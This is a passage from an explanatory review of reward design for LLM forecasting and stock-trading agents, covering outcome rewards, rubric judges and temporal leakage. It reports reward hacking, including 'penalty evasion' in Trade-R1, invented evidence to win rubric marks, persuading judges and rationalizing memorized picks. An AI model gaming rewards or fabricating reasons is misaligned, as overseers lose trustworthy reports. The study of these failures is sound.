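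| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Model after training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the market. The trained model's advantage over o1 is close to the 0.01 in the worked example, so 1,265 questions would be enough to detect it if they were independent. Part of the gain may come from combining seven forecasts, since a single forecast from a model trained on the original 10,000 questions scored 0.199. The market remained clearly better, but the trained model made a profit in simulated betting, almost all of it on questions where the market price was between 40 and 60 percent.

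### How a proper score can still produce false certainty

Some versions of the model drifted towards forecasts of 0 and 1. One version, trained with GRPO, gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event. Its output described the chance as extremely low. Turtel and colleagues attribute the drift to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation.

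Suppose an event has a 90 percent chance and the model makes two forecasts, 0.9 and 1.0. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.01 and 0. If it doesn't, they are −0.81 and −1. After the division, the closer forecast always gets +1 and the other −1, however large the mistake. This discards the information that made the reward proper. The forecast of 1.0 is closer nine times in ten, so it gets +0.8 on average and training reinforces it. If only the group's average were subtracted, it would get +0.005 nine times in ten and −0.095 the tenth time, for an average of −0.005, and training would favour 0.9, the true probability.

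With ordinary GRPO, 39.3 percent of forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale. Without the division, the share fell to 7.9 percent, though some answers switched to Chinese or became gibberish. Some events are nearly certain, so extreme forecasts aren't necessarily wrong, and calibration is a better test. The version without the division, trained on the larger set, had a calibration error of 0.054, not far from the market's 0.043.

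Training repeatedly on the same questions can cause the same drift. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that after enough passes a model may give forecasts near 0 or 100 percent on all of them. When a question's answer is known, the forecast that earns the most reward is the answer itself, even if the true chance beforehand was 50 percent.

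### Questions and answers from the news

Betting markets cover a limited range of subjects. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, instead generated questions from news articles. Their system takes a collection of articles published up to a certain date, writes a yes-or-no question about something that should resolve later, and gives the forecasting model only those articles. Another language model, the *resolver*, reads later news and determines what happened. It isn't given the forecast, and training doesn't change it. The researchers discard any question it can't answer with high confidence.

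The researchers trained Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on 5,120 questions with forecast dates from July 2024 to January 2025. The model made four attempts at each question. Each attempt's reward was its log score, and the learning rule subtracted the average reward of the four attempts without dividing by their standard deviation. The test set had 500 questions from the same generator as the training questions and 293 that people had written for Metaculus, a forecasting site, all with forecast dates from February 2025 onwards.

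On the Metaculus questions, training improved the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and roughly halved the calibration error, from 0.218 to 0.104. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. On the generated questions, the score improved from 0.243 to 0.198. These are large gains, but the untrained model was hardly better than always answering 50 percent. The comparison covers only Qwen models, so it doesn't show how the trained model would compare with Metaculus's human forecasters. Most of the researchers behind the Polymarket study, and all of those behind *Future-as-Label*, work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company with its own system for generating such questions.

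### Learning from yesterday's forecasts

Both studies trained on events that were already over. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Every evening at 20:00, the system collects questions from 72 websites and keeps 500 that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The model has to search the web at least once before it gives a probability, and the system stores the model's searches, reasoning and forecast. At 20:30 the next evening, the system looks up the answers, calculates the rewards (again the negative Brier score) and updates the model.

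Han and colleagues ran this loop for eight days with three small open models. They then gave all nine daily versions of each model the same 500 questions. Accuracy, Brier score and calibration generally improved from the first version to the last. On a separate benchmark of at most 50 harder questions a day, all three agents improved over five days, and some trained agents beat GPT-5.4 with web search on some days. Those daily wins are weak evidence, because with so few questions they could easily be due to luck. The 500 questions also came from a single day, and forecasts about the same day's weather or markets can be wrong together.

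The agents could also look up the odds on betting sites. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a substantial advantage and leave measuring its effect to later work. An agent may therefore have improved partly by learning to find and copy the odds. Copying the odds is fine for a user who wants a good forecast, but most questions a company would ask its agent have no betting market.

On average, the system could not retrieve an answer by the next evening for 35.65 percent of the questions, and it discarded them. This wastes work and can bias the training. Suppose 40 of 100 events happen, and the answer is missing for 10 percent of those that happen and 50 percent of those that don't. The system keeps 36 questions answered yes and 30 answered no, so the model learns that such events happen about 55 percent of the time instead of 40. Han and colleagues don't report whether missing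 answers were more often yes or no.

Next-day questions also limit what the agent can learn. The water utility's question about its pump was asked in November and resolved in April, so this system would discard it after one evening. A live system could store such forecasts for months, but it would learn very slowly, and Han and colleagues leave longer delays as an open problem.

Lee and colleagues suggest using a market's later price as a stand-in for the outcome, which partly avoids the wait. If an event's true chance is 0.7, a single outcome is typically off by about 0.46, because it can only be 0 or 1. A price that is consistently off by 0.05 is much more accurate for one event, but the average of about 84 similar outcomes would be just as accurate, and the average of more outcomes would be more accurate. Prices are therefore most useful for events that happen rarely, such as presidential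 elections. A model trained only on prices would struggle to beat them. Other researchers avoid the wait by grading a forecaster's research with a rubric before the event.

### Asking about the past as if it were the future

The other way to avoid waiting is *backtesting*, in which researchers pretend that today is a past date and ask about events whose outcomes are now known. But the model, the search engine or the question may contain information from after the pretended date, a problem known as *temporal leakage*. Leakage makes a forecaster look better than it is in a test, and during training it rewards the model for remembering instead of searching and reasoning.

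The choice of questions can give away answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not be known until she turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, could be answered from the test date in a similar way. They propose using only questions for which every possible answer could be known by the time of the test. Turtel and colleagues similarly limited their Polymarket test set to questions that had been due to close by the time they built it.

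Questions written from news reports after the event have a different problem. Newspapers mostly report what happened, so a question can hint at its own answer. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would ask without having read the story. Even weak classifiers exceeded 80 percent accuracy on the dataset's yes-or-no questions by exploiting such hints. The generator in *Future-as-Label* avoids this problem by writing each question from articles published before the forecast date.

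Search engines also leak information about later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and asked for results from before 2020, they got pages about US politics, although the date only became strongly associated with politics after the attack on the Capitol in 2021. Some pages carry the wrong date. Others are dated correctly but rank highly because of later events, so a filter that checks each page for later facts won't catch them.

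A model's training data may include events after the cutoff its developer states. GPT-4o normally gives its cutoff as October 2023 and answers that it has no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date of the meeting. They caution that this might have been a guess, because the press was already discussing a visit in October. The safe cutoff to assume is the model's release date. The training questions in *Future-as-Label* don't meet that standard, because they date from before Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025. The model scored near chance before it was trained on them, which suggests that it wasn't recalling many answers, but the training could have rewarded it for starting to recall them.

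A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) argues that this confuses memory of the outcomes with *recency*, because a model also forecasts worse after its cutoff as its general knowledge of the world goes out of date. The paper reports no significant leakage, at the dates it tested, in five models whose scores had looked better on events before the cutoff.

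*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes checking the reasoning instead. Its method splits the explanation for a forecast into separate claims, finds out when each became known, and has the model forecast again without any that became known after the forecast's cutoff date. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't work, because models can't reliably identify when they learned something. The method catches later knowledge only if it appears in the explanation, so a remembered result could still influence the forecast undetected.

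### Good rewards for bad reasons

As with the misread vibration log, an outcome reward can reinforce a mistake. Suppose the polls put an election at 50–50, one attempt says 0.5, and another misreads a poll and says 0.9. If the favoured candidate wins, the misreading gets the better reward. Over many such elections, the mistake would lose more reward than it gained, since a forecast of 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.41, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 (lower is better). But elections are rare, and a model may see only a few questions on which that mistake matters. Lee and colleagues consider the problem worse in forecasting, where a confident guess can earn a high reward without any argument, than in mathematics, where a wrong argument seldom leads to the right answer.

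The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) warns that rewarding a model on a single result may teach it to write explanations that fit the result rather than the evidence available at the time. It describes this effect as possible, not established. One proposed remedy is to compare the forecast with how often the event occurred in similar situations, so the target might be 0.6 instead of 1. This requires deciding which situations count as similar, and small groups give noisy rates.

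Reading the explanation may not reveal the problem. Xu and colleagues cite research on models' internal activity which found that many forecasts are largely settled before the model writes any reasoning. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the model arrived at its number, though the research doesn't prove that the written reasoning always justifies an answer that was already fixed.

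Some developers already reward more than the outcome. In the Polymarket study, one safeguard against gibberish was an automatic scorer that could add reward for a good explanation. Lee and colleagues recommend having model judges assess the reasoning, or asking related questions to check whether the forecasts are consistent. A judge can catch a misread poll before the election, but the model can then also earn reward by persuading the judge.

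### When the answer itself is in doubt

All three training studies mostly avoid fuzzy questions. Han and colleagues filter out those that public evidence can't settle, and *Future-as-Label* drops the ones its resolver is unsure about. This makes the scores more reliable, but the results provide little evidence about questions such as Lee and colleagues' example of whether ChatGPT has been good for English teaching. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model could revisit such a question with later information and use its own probability as the label. That label would again be a judgement, though a better-informed one.

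A resolver can also be wrong about clear questions. Random errors only add noise, but systematic errors teach the model to forecast what the resolver records instead of what happens. Suppose that events of a certain kind happen 30 percent of the time, and the resolver misses a third of those that happen because they got little press. It will record 20 percent, and the model will earn the best reward by forecasting 20 percent. Turtel and colleagues argue in *Future-as-Label* that resolver errors only add noise, because the resolver never sees the forecast and the forecaster can't influence it, but neither condition prevents a systematic error like this one.

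### Why defenders prefer outcomes to judges

Supporters of this approach can accept most of these objections and still prefer outcomes. Turtel and colleagues argue in *Future-as-Label* that a model judge looks at the same information as the forecaster and may share its blind spots, whereas an outcome adds evidence that neither had. Persuasion can also raise a rating, as when the shop assistant in *RLHS* told customers that a television had 8K, but it cannot change an outcome such as the temperature in Dallas.

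This argument is strong for forecasts of events that the agent can't affect, but weaker when people act on the forecasts. If the maintenance planner estimates a 15 percent chance that the pump will fail, the engineer replaces it and the forecast is never scored. If the estimate is 4 percent, she leaves the pump in place and finds out in April whether it failed. The utility would collect outcomes mainly for the pumps that the agent rated safe, and would rarely discover that the agent had been too pessimistic about the others.

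## Forecasting research graded before the event

If the utility grades the research behind each estimate instead of waiting for outcomes, it can grade every estimate in November, including those for pumps that the engineer then replaces. Researchers have begun to check forecasting agents this way before the outcome is known, and they need outcomes only to check whether the grades were good.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

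The simplest check is whether an agent's forecasts are consistent with each other, which requires no knowledge of the event. Suppose an agent gives a 0.6 chance that a bill will pass and, in answer to a separate question, a 0.5 chance that it won't. The two numbers should add up to 1, so at least one is wrong. Lowering them to 0.55 and 0.45 would reduce the sum of their Brier scores by 0.005 whether or not the bill passed.

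Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten checks of this kind in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. One compares the forecasts for a question and its paraphrase. Another tests whether the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both. They treated the forecasts as prices and measured each contradiction by the profit a bettor could guarantee by trading against them. In the negation check, the chances that an event will and won't happen should add up to 1. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5 miss that total by 0.1 and guarantee a profit of about one cent in their set-up. Forecasts nearer the ends of the scale, such as 0.89 and 0.01, miss it by the same amount but guarantee almost six cents. They counted one cent or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on more than half of the pairs.

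They also compared models' Brier scores on resolved questions with how often the models contradicted themselves. The correlation varied widely, from 0.92 for one check on conditional probabilities to −0.36 for the negation check on questions from news articles. For all ten checks combined, it was between 0.49 and 0.85. However, stronger models tend to do better at everything, and the models' error rates on a general academic exam also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.38 and 0.55 on the two sets of questions. Consistency therefore seems to be some indication of forecasting skill, but perhaps not a much better one than an exam score.

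A model's forecasts can also be consistent but uninformative. A model that answers 50 percent to every question passes the negation and paraphrase checks perfectly. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove one kind of contradiction, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate, or more consistent on the other checks. They warn that a model trained for consistency could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better. The same concern applies to newer proposals such as the continuous penalty for incoherence in *Revealed Rationality* (2026). Consistency checks also can't catch the misread vibration log, because a planner that gives the pump a 4 percent chance of failing and a 96 percent chance of surviving is consistent.

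Simple consistency checks may no longer separate the best models. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models scored very well on consistency between possible outcomes of the same event. But agents still contradict themselves when they research related questions separately. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues found this with a GPT-5.1 agent that could search the news. They trained a smaller model to read a group of related forecasts, with the reasoning behind each, and revise them. This reduced contradictions by 82 to 90 percent and improved the Brier score by 9.3 percent, from 0.152 to 0.138.

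Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7 percent. An untrained language model that reconciled the forecasts removed every contradiction but made the Brier score 4 percent worse. Contradictions are therefore a sign that something is wrong, but correcting them well requires reading the research. Some of the gain may come from running the agent more often, since averaging ten forecasts of the same question improved the score by 6.6 percent. The smaller model learned partly from the outcomes of past questions, so the method still needs ground truth for training.

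### Marks for each stretch of research

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) grades an agent's research directly and uses the grades as rewards. The agent, DeepForecaster, is a trained version of Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters. It searches the web, reads pages, and periodically "folds" its findings into a notebook. The notebook holds its current probabilities, its reasons, the evidence, a summary of its searches and a list of what to look up next. The system then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues with only the question and the notebook. The work between two folds is called a *segment*.

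In one example, the agent had a day to estimate the probability that Campbell's, the soup company, would report quarterly earnings above $0.39 a share. It found that analysts expected $0.39 or $0.40 and had been lowering their estimates, while the company's guidance implied about $0.42. After four segments it settled on 0.34. A reader can judge whether the evidence supports that number without knowing what Campbell's later reported.

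The rubric is called SEIPH, after its five parts:

- **Search:** the agent looks for information that could change the forecast, covers the main unknowns, and stops when further searching adds little.
- **Evidence:** it uses identifiable and authoritative sources, checks that they are current and concern the right event, and doesn't treat rumours or repeated reports as independent support.
- **Inference:** it separates facts from assumptions, considers the main competing scenario, and explains how the present evidence could lead to the outcome.
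- **Probability:** its probabilities follow the balance of evidence, start from something like a base rate or market price, and change in proportion to what it learns.
- **History:** its notebook reports the findings accurately, keeps conflicting evidence, and gives the next segment what it needs.

Each part has three criteria. A model judge, GLM-5.2, gives 0, 1 or 2 marks for each criterion, so a segment can earn up to 30 marks. Its score *U* is its marks divided by 30, and its reward *r* is

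*r* = *U* if the judge finds no critical violation, and *r* = −1 if it finds one.

If the segment has no notebook to assess, the judge leaves out History and averages the other four parts. Critical violations include made-up or untraceable facts, a notebook that distorts the findings, and a forecast about the wrong event or date. Without the rule on critical violations, a well-written segment with one invented figure might lose only a few marks.

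The penalty can work even if the judge misses most inventions. Suppose making up an analyst's estimate would raise a segment's score from 0.6 to 0.9, and the judge catches it with probability *c*. The expected reward is then 0.9(1 − *c*) − *c*, which is less than 0.6 when *c* is above about 16 percent. The penalty discourages only the kinds of invention that the judge sometimes catches.

The judge sees one segment at a time, along with the notebook from earlier segments, which it is instructed to accept as valid. If the judge misses a false entry once, every later segment can therefore rely on that entry without penalty. The same problem arose when the sub-agent's summary of the vibration log left out the odd reading. Xu and colleagues add that agents can write coherent traces whose conclusions don't follow from the earlier steps. The Inference and Probability parts check for this fault,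 but the judge can't tell whether the agent chose its number first and looked for reasons afterwards.

### Why grades could be less noisy than outcomes

Chai and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to prefer such grades. Let *V*<sub>before</sub> be the final reward the agent can expect when a segment starts, and *V*<sub>after</sub> the final reward it can expect when the segment ends. The ideal score for the segment is *V*<sub>after</sub> − *V*<sub>before</sub>. They prove that replacing the outcome reward with this score leaves the average training signal for the segment unchanged and removes the variance caused by later events.

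Suppose the final reward is the negative Brier score, and the agent expects −0.25 when the segment starts. After doing the research, it correctly forecasts a probability of 0.7, for which the expected reward is −0.21. The ideal score for the segment is therefore +0.04. An outcome reward, measured from the same starting point, would be +0.16 if the event happened and −0.24 if it didn't. These also average +0.04, but with a standard deviation of about 0.18. It would take about 21 such questions to reduce the standard error to 0.04, which is still as large as the average reward.

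The theorem assumes that the rubric is *calibrated*, which here means that its score equals the change in expected reward. SEIPH doesn't measure that change. A careful search that finds nothing useful has an ideal score of about zero, or slightly less, yet it could earn nearly all 30 marks. A run's ideal scores also add up to the same total however the agent divides its work, but SEIPH gives a higher total to five competent segments than to three. Training did make the agents fold slightly more often, from an average of 3.71 times per run to 3.95 with PPO and 4.22 with GRPO. Chai and colleagues interpret this as more focused research, which is also plausible.

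The paper extends the theorem to imperfect rubrics and shows that grades keep their advantage if their error is smaller than the noise they remove. The experiments don't measure that error for SEIPH. More training data would average out the luck in outcomes, but not a judge's consistent bias, such as overrating confident writing.

### Flawed research that was right just as often

Chai and colleagues examined 150 runs by advanced agents on 30 live Polymarket questions. They checked the runs by hand and found errors such as overstated evidence and changes in probability without enough support. Runs with detected errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them. The researchers conclude that outcomes can't be used to detect errors in the reasoning process.

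Thirty questions are too few to support this conclusion. If half of the runs contained errors and about 70 percent of the forecasts were right, the difference between the two groups would have a standard error of about 7.5 percentage points, even if all 150 runs were independent. A real difference of 10 points could easily go unnoticed. Counting forecasts only as right or wrong also misses some of the damage from reasoning errors. If an event has a 60 percent chance and an agent overstates the evidence and says 95 percent, it is right as often as an agent that says 60 percent, but its expected Brier score is 0.36 instead of 0.24.

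Taken at face value, the finding is a problem for the rubric as well as for grading by outcomes. If these errors made no difference to the expected result, the ideal score in the theorem would not penalize them, and teaching an agent to avoid them would not improve its forecasts. SEIPH can improve forecasts only if the errors do harm on average, even though a single outcome seldom reveals them. Researchers could test this by comparing SEIPH scores with Brier scores on several hundred resolved questions, but Chai and colleagues do not report such a comparison. Invented evidence would still be worth penalizing even if it did not affect accuracy, since an engineer who reads the agent's reasons may use them for other decisions.

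### Scores on 126 questions

In training, Qwen3.6 first learned to use the notebook by imitating 4,730 example segments, which GLM-5.2 had screened for invented facts and other errors. It then practised with SEIPH rewards on 680 questions that resolved only after training, so it could not look up the answers. Chai and colleagues tested the trained agent on 126 Polymarket questions, most of them due to resolve the next day, and 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark.

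| Forecaster | Brier score, Polymarket | Brier score, ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, untrained | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3.6, untrained, with notebook | 0.193 | – |
| Qwen3.6 after imitation | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| DeepForecaster, GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| DeepForecaster, PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.153 | 0.199 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.172 | 0.175 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.205 | 0.184 |
| Market price | 0.134 | – |

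On the Polymarket questions, the PPO version's lead of 0.006 over DeepSeek-V4-Pro is best treated as a tie. If two agents' forecasts typically differ by ten percentage points, it takes more than 900 independent questions to establish a lead that small. The market's lead of 0.013 over DeepForecaster isn't secure either, since establishing it would take about 200 questions. The rival agents also had no notebook, and a notebook alone improved the untrained Qwen3.6 by 0.028.

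DeepForecaster's improvement over the untrained model is much larger, but only part of it comes from the rubric rewards. On Polymarket, training with these rewards after imitation improved the score by 0.015 with PPO and 0.002 with GRPO. On ForecastBench, the gains were 0.041 with PPO, which is the best evidence that the rewards helped, and 0.016 with GRPO. On FutureX, a benchmark of questions about the coming week, GRPO improved on imitation but PPO did not.

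The judge, GLM-5.2, was a weaker forecaster than the agent it helped to train. It scored 0.174 on the Polymarket questions, though it too worked without the notebook. This is encouraging for scalable oversight because it suggests that a judge can recognize good research without being able to forecast as well as the agent it grades.

As with *FutureWorld*, some of the gain may have come from consulting betting odds. The rubric gives marks for starting from a market price, and the agents could find Polymarket's prices online. One question was whether anyone would say "Leprechaun" in an episode of a television series. The GRPO agent began at 0.04, then raised its forecast to 0.94 after learning that a central character was half-leprechaun and that the market favoured yes. Someone did say the word. Both pieces of evidence were reasonable to use, but there is no betting market for the engineer's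 pump.

Chai and colleagues did not train a comparable agent on outcomes, so the results don't show that grading the research works better than waiting for outcomes. For next-day questions, waiting would also have meant only a short delay. The rubric would be most useful for questions like the engineer's, which take months to resolve, but these short tests provide little evidence about whether its grades would be reliable there.

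### One reward for the whole run

In another experiment, Chai and colleagues used the same rubric but gave each run a single reward. The agent trained this way with PPO did worse on the Polymarket questions than the untrained one. Its Brier score rose from 0.221 to 0.238, and its accuracy fell from 69.8 to 65.1 percent. Its ForecastBench score hardly changed. With GRPO, the single reward worked well, with Brier scores of 0.162 on Polymarket and 0.179 on ForecastBench, close to those of the GRPO agent rewarded for each segment.

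They take these results as support for rewarding segments separately. But the agents with a single reward also had no notebook and started from the untrained model, while the others had already learned by imitation. Any of these differences could explain why PPO failed. Giving notebook agents one reward per run, from the same starting point, would isolate the effect of rewarding segments separately. The PPO result is still a warning that a sensible rubric can make an agent worse.

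### Judging the reasoning with hindsight

Another way to check whether good research goes with correct forecasts is to wait for the event and then identify which evidence mattered. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) does this with 345 questions that had already resolved. An agent is given a simulated current date, usually halfway between when the question opened and when it resolved, and can search only articles published before that date. It submits a forecast and its sources. In some versions it also draws a graph of the events it expects to cause the outcome.

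Other agents, which know the outcome, build a reference graph from later reports. *Source precision* is the share of the forecaster's sources that also appear in the reference evidence. *Key-event recall* is the share of the reference graph's five most important events that the forecaster included, with similar wording and a date within seven days.

The main comparison used six models on 120 of the questions. Chi and colleagues excluded questions that had opened before a model's training cutoff, which affected GPT-5.4 the most. Without search, the model was right on 69.2 percent of all the questions but only 52.7 percent of those that remained, which suggests temporal leakage in the excluded questions.

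| What the agent could do | Measure | Correct forecasts | Incorrect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a graph, without search | Key-event recall | 5.1% | 4.7% |
| Search, without a graph | Source precision | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Search and draw a graph | Key-event recall | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Search and draw a graph | Source precision | 62.6% | 48.0% |

Correct forecasts had clearly better sources than incorrect ones only when agents both searched and drew a graph, and even then not for every model. Gemini 3 Pro's correct forecasts had a source precision of 74.4 percent, compared with 45.3 percent for its incorrect ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash's incorrect forecasts had slightly better sources than its correct ones, but it made only 21 incorrect forecasts.

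Search raised average accuracy from 58.7 to 68.8 percent, but adding a graph lowered it to 64.4 percent. Chi and colleagues suggest that agents can find relevant evidence and still fail to turn it into a good probability. A rubric that graded only sources and causal explanations could therefore give a poor forecaster high marks, which is a reason to grade the probability separately, as SEIPH does.

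The reference graphs are uncertain. Human reviewers accepted 68.3 percent of the 492 events they checked and rejected 23 percent for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event. They did not check every causal link. Low recall is partly unavoidable because some key events had not yet happened on the simulated date.

Knowing the outcome can bias the grades as well. An agent that explains why something happened will tend to select articles that point towards it. A forecaster that relied on sensible articles pointing the other way would then score low on source precision because its forecast was wrong, even if its research was sound. This could account for some of the gap between correct and incorrect forecasts. The engineer would be prone to the same bias in April, when one odd vibration reading would look decisive if the pump had failed and like noise if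 it had survived. Grading in November avoids this bias, but the person or model giving the grade may still misread the log as the planner did.

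## Trading agents rewarded by noisy returns

Chai and colleagues trained their forecaster on grades for its research and left outcomes out of the reward. Outcomes seem more worth using for an agent that picks shares, because they arrive within days and are free to collect, though a share's return over two weeks is mostly luck. *Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses both grades and returns. A model judge grades the agent's reasoning, and the grade determines how much the return counts towards the reward.

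### A return as signal plus noise

Sun and colleagues write the return on the agent's picks as

*r* = *r*<sub>true</sub> + *ξ*,

where *r*<sub>true</sub> is the part that the agent's reasoning justifies and *ξ* is luck, which averages zero. Suppose sound analysis is worth 0.5 percent over ten days, and luck has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A sound pick then makes money 54 percent of the time and a worthless one 50 percent. It would take about 400 independent picks for the average gain from sound analysis to stand two standard errors above zero, and picks made on the same day aren't independent, because shares tend to move together.

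Training for an earlier trading agent, Trading-R1, aimed to reduce the noise in the returns themselves. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), the procedure divided future returns by their recent volatility and sorted the results into five labels, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". This keeps the most volatile shares from dominating, but the label still depends partly on luck.

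Nobody can observe *r*<sub>true</sub>, so Sun and colleagues look for clues to it in the agent's reasoning. If an agent's evidence doesn't support its reasons for buying a share, they assume any profit was probably luck.

### Comparing evidence, reasoning and decision

Each day the agent receives a briefing of about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) with news, prices and comments from executives and analysts. It also gets one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for companies that pay reliable dividends. It writes out its reasoning and names the shares to trade. The judge, a model called Doubao-seed-1.8, then gives three scores between 0 and 1:

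- **Evidence and reasoning:** do the facts in the briefing support what the agent wrote?
- **Reasoning and decision:** does the trade follow from the analysis?
- **Evidence and decision:** do the facts themselves support the trade?

The reasoning score *s* is the average of the three scores. If an agent misreads a profit warning as good news and buys, the trade still follows from its analysis, so the second score might be 0.9. The other two might be 0.1 and 0.2, which would give an *s* of 0.4.

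Language models often miss details in very long texts, so the judge reads only extracts, about 10,000 tokens on average. A program finds the passages that mention a chosen share and keeps those closest in meaning to the agent's answer. This means that if a report on a new tariff doesn't name a company the tariff will hurt, the judge never sees the report when checking an answer about that company. It may also miss a passage that contradicts the agent in quite different words.

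### Weighting gains and losses

If the reward is the return *r* multiplied by the reasoning score *s*, an agent gets no reward for an unsupported profit, but also no penalty for an unsupported loss. When the return is −5 percent, an agent with perfect reasoning (*s* = 1) gets a reward of −5, while one with worthless reasoning (*s* = 0) gets 0.

The agent writes its reasoning before it knows the return, but if it can tell that some picks are likely to lose, it can learn to justify those picks badly. When Sun and colleagues trained an agent this way, its reasoning score averaged 0.711 on profitable picks and 0.578 on losing ones. They call this "penalty evasion". Part of the gap could also be due to poor reasoning leading to losses.

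Their solution is to treat gains and losses differently:

- reward = *r*(0.5 + *s*) if *r* is positive;
- reward = *r*(2 − *s*) if *r* is zero or negative.

They also tested simple addition, *r* + 2*s*. The table gives the rewards for a gain and a loss of 5 percent, with *r* in percentage points.

| Return | Reasoning score | *r* × *s* | *r* + 2*s* | Asymmetric reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7.5 |
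| +5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| −5 | 1 | −5 | −3 | −5 |
| −5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | −10 |

Under the asymmetric reward, better reasoning is worth 5 points here whether the share rises or falls, so the agent no longer gains by making bad arguments for a share that falls. Simply adding the terms also removes that incentive, but *Janus-Q* (2026) objects that trading rewards of this kind let one goal offset another. A return two points higher fully makes up for worthless reasoning.

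The asymmetric reward has a milder version of the same problem. A groundless pick that gains 5 percent earns +2.5, while a well-supported pick that loses 5 percent earns −5, so the lucky guess still gets the higher reward. Careless reasoning earns less than careful reasoning only on average. If gains and losses of 5 percent are equally likely, an agent with *s* = 0 averages −3.75 and one with *s* = 1 averages +1.25.

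### Does the reward remove the luck?

Sun and colleagues argue that their reward suppresses noise because, when the reasoning is worthless and the return is positive, the reward is half the return and its variance falls by 75 percent. This is correct for gains, but when the reasoning is worthless and the return is negative, the reward is twice the return and its variance is four times as large.

It is easier to see the combined effect by rewriting both formulas as one:

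reward = 1.25*r* + (*s* − 0.75)|*r*|,

where |*r*| is the size of the return regardless of its sign. The first term contains all the luck in *r*, however good or bad the reasoning. In the even bet on ±5 percent, the reward's standard deviation is 6.25 for *s* = 0 and for *s* = 1, compared with 5 for the return itself. The grade therefore doesn't filter out luck. It adds a bonus or a penalty that grows with the size of the move.

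When *s* is above 0.75, the second term also gives a larger bonus for larger moves, even if the agent has no idea which way the share will go. With perfect reasoning scores, an even bet on ±5 percent earns 1.25 on average and an even bet on ±10 percent earns 2.5. An agent could therefore gain by writing well-grounded arguments for volatile shares. Sun and colleagues criticize rewards based on profit alone for encouraging agents to exploit volatility, but their own formula may also encourage this to some extent.

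The training algorithm, GRPO, compares eight answers to each briefing. It subtracts the group's average reward, which removes any luck that all eight share, such as a good fortnight for the whole market. It then divides by the group's standard deviation, which should weaken the incentive to pick volatile shares because it reduces the advantage of an unusually large reward. *FinSMART* (2026), which trains a model to judge the sentiment of financial news, relies on this property, treating the size of a market reward as a weak signal and learning from how the answers rank.

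The division also gives the asymmetric reward an advantage over the additive reward *r* + 2*s*. If every return in a group doubles on a turbulent day, the asymmetric rewards double too and the division cancels the change, so reasoning keeps the same weight relative to returns. With the additive reward, reasoning would count for less on turbulent days.

### Four months in two markets

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Chinese shares from July 2024 to June 2025. The return *r* was the ten-day return on the agent's picks, after trading costs, minus that of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. With about 240 trading days and 15 investment styles, there were roughly 3,600 prompts, but they covered only about 24 separate ten-day periods, which is little variety for learning what makes shares rise.

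The tests ran from July to October 2025. For each market, the researchers combined the picks made under different styles into one portfolio and replaced a tenth of it each day. None of the agents had trained on US shares. The figures after ± are standard deviations, which for the trained agents come from five training runs.

| Agent | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Return, US | Reasoning score, US |
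|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market index | 17.9% | – | 10.4% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 32.6% ± 2.6 | 0.897 | 16.9% ± 4.0 | 0.774 |
| Trained on returns alone | 37.6% ± 1.8 | 0.437 | 12.6% ± 1.2 | 0.659 |
| Trained on *r* + 2*s* | 39.4% ± 1.2 | 0.956 | 11.4% ± 2.8 | 0.758 |
| Trained on asymmetric reward | 37.8% ± 1.7 | 0.974 | 15.3% ± 4.3 | 0.777 |
| DeepSeek-R1, untrained | 26.8% | 0.575 | 21.3% | 0.471 |

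The clearest result came from the agent trained on returns alone, which earned five points more in China than the untrained model while its reasoning score fell by half. A manager who looked only at profits would have missed the decline in reasoning. Sun and colleagues think the agent had memorized which shares did well during training and invented reasons for buying them. The drop in its US returns fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

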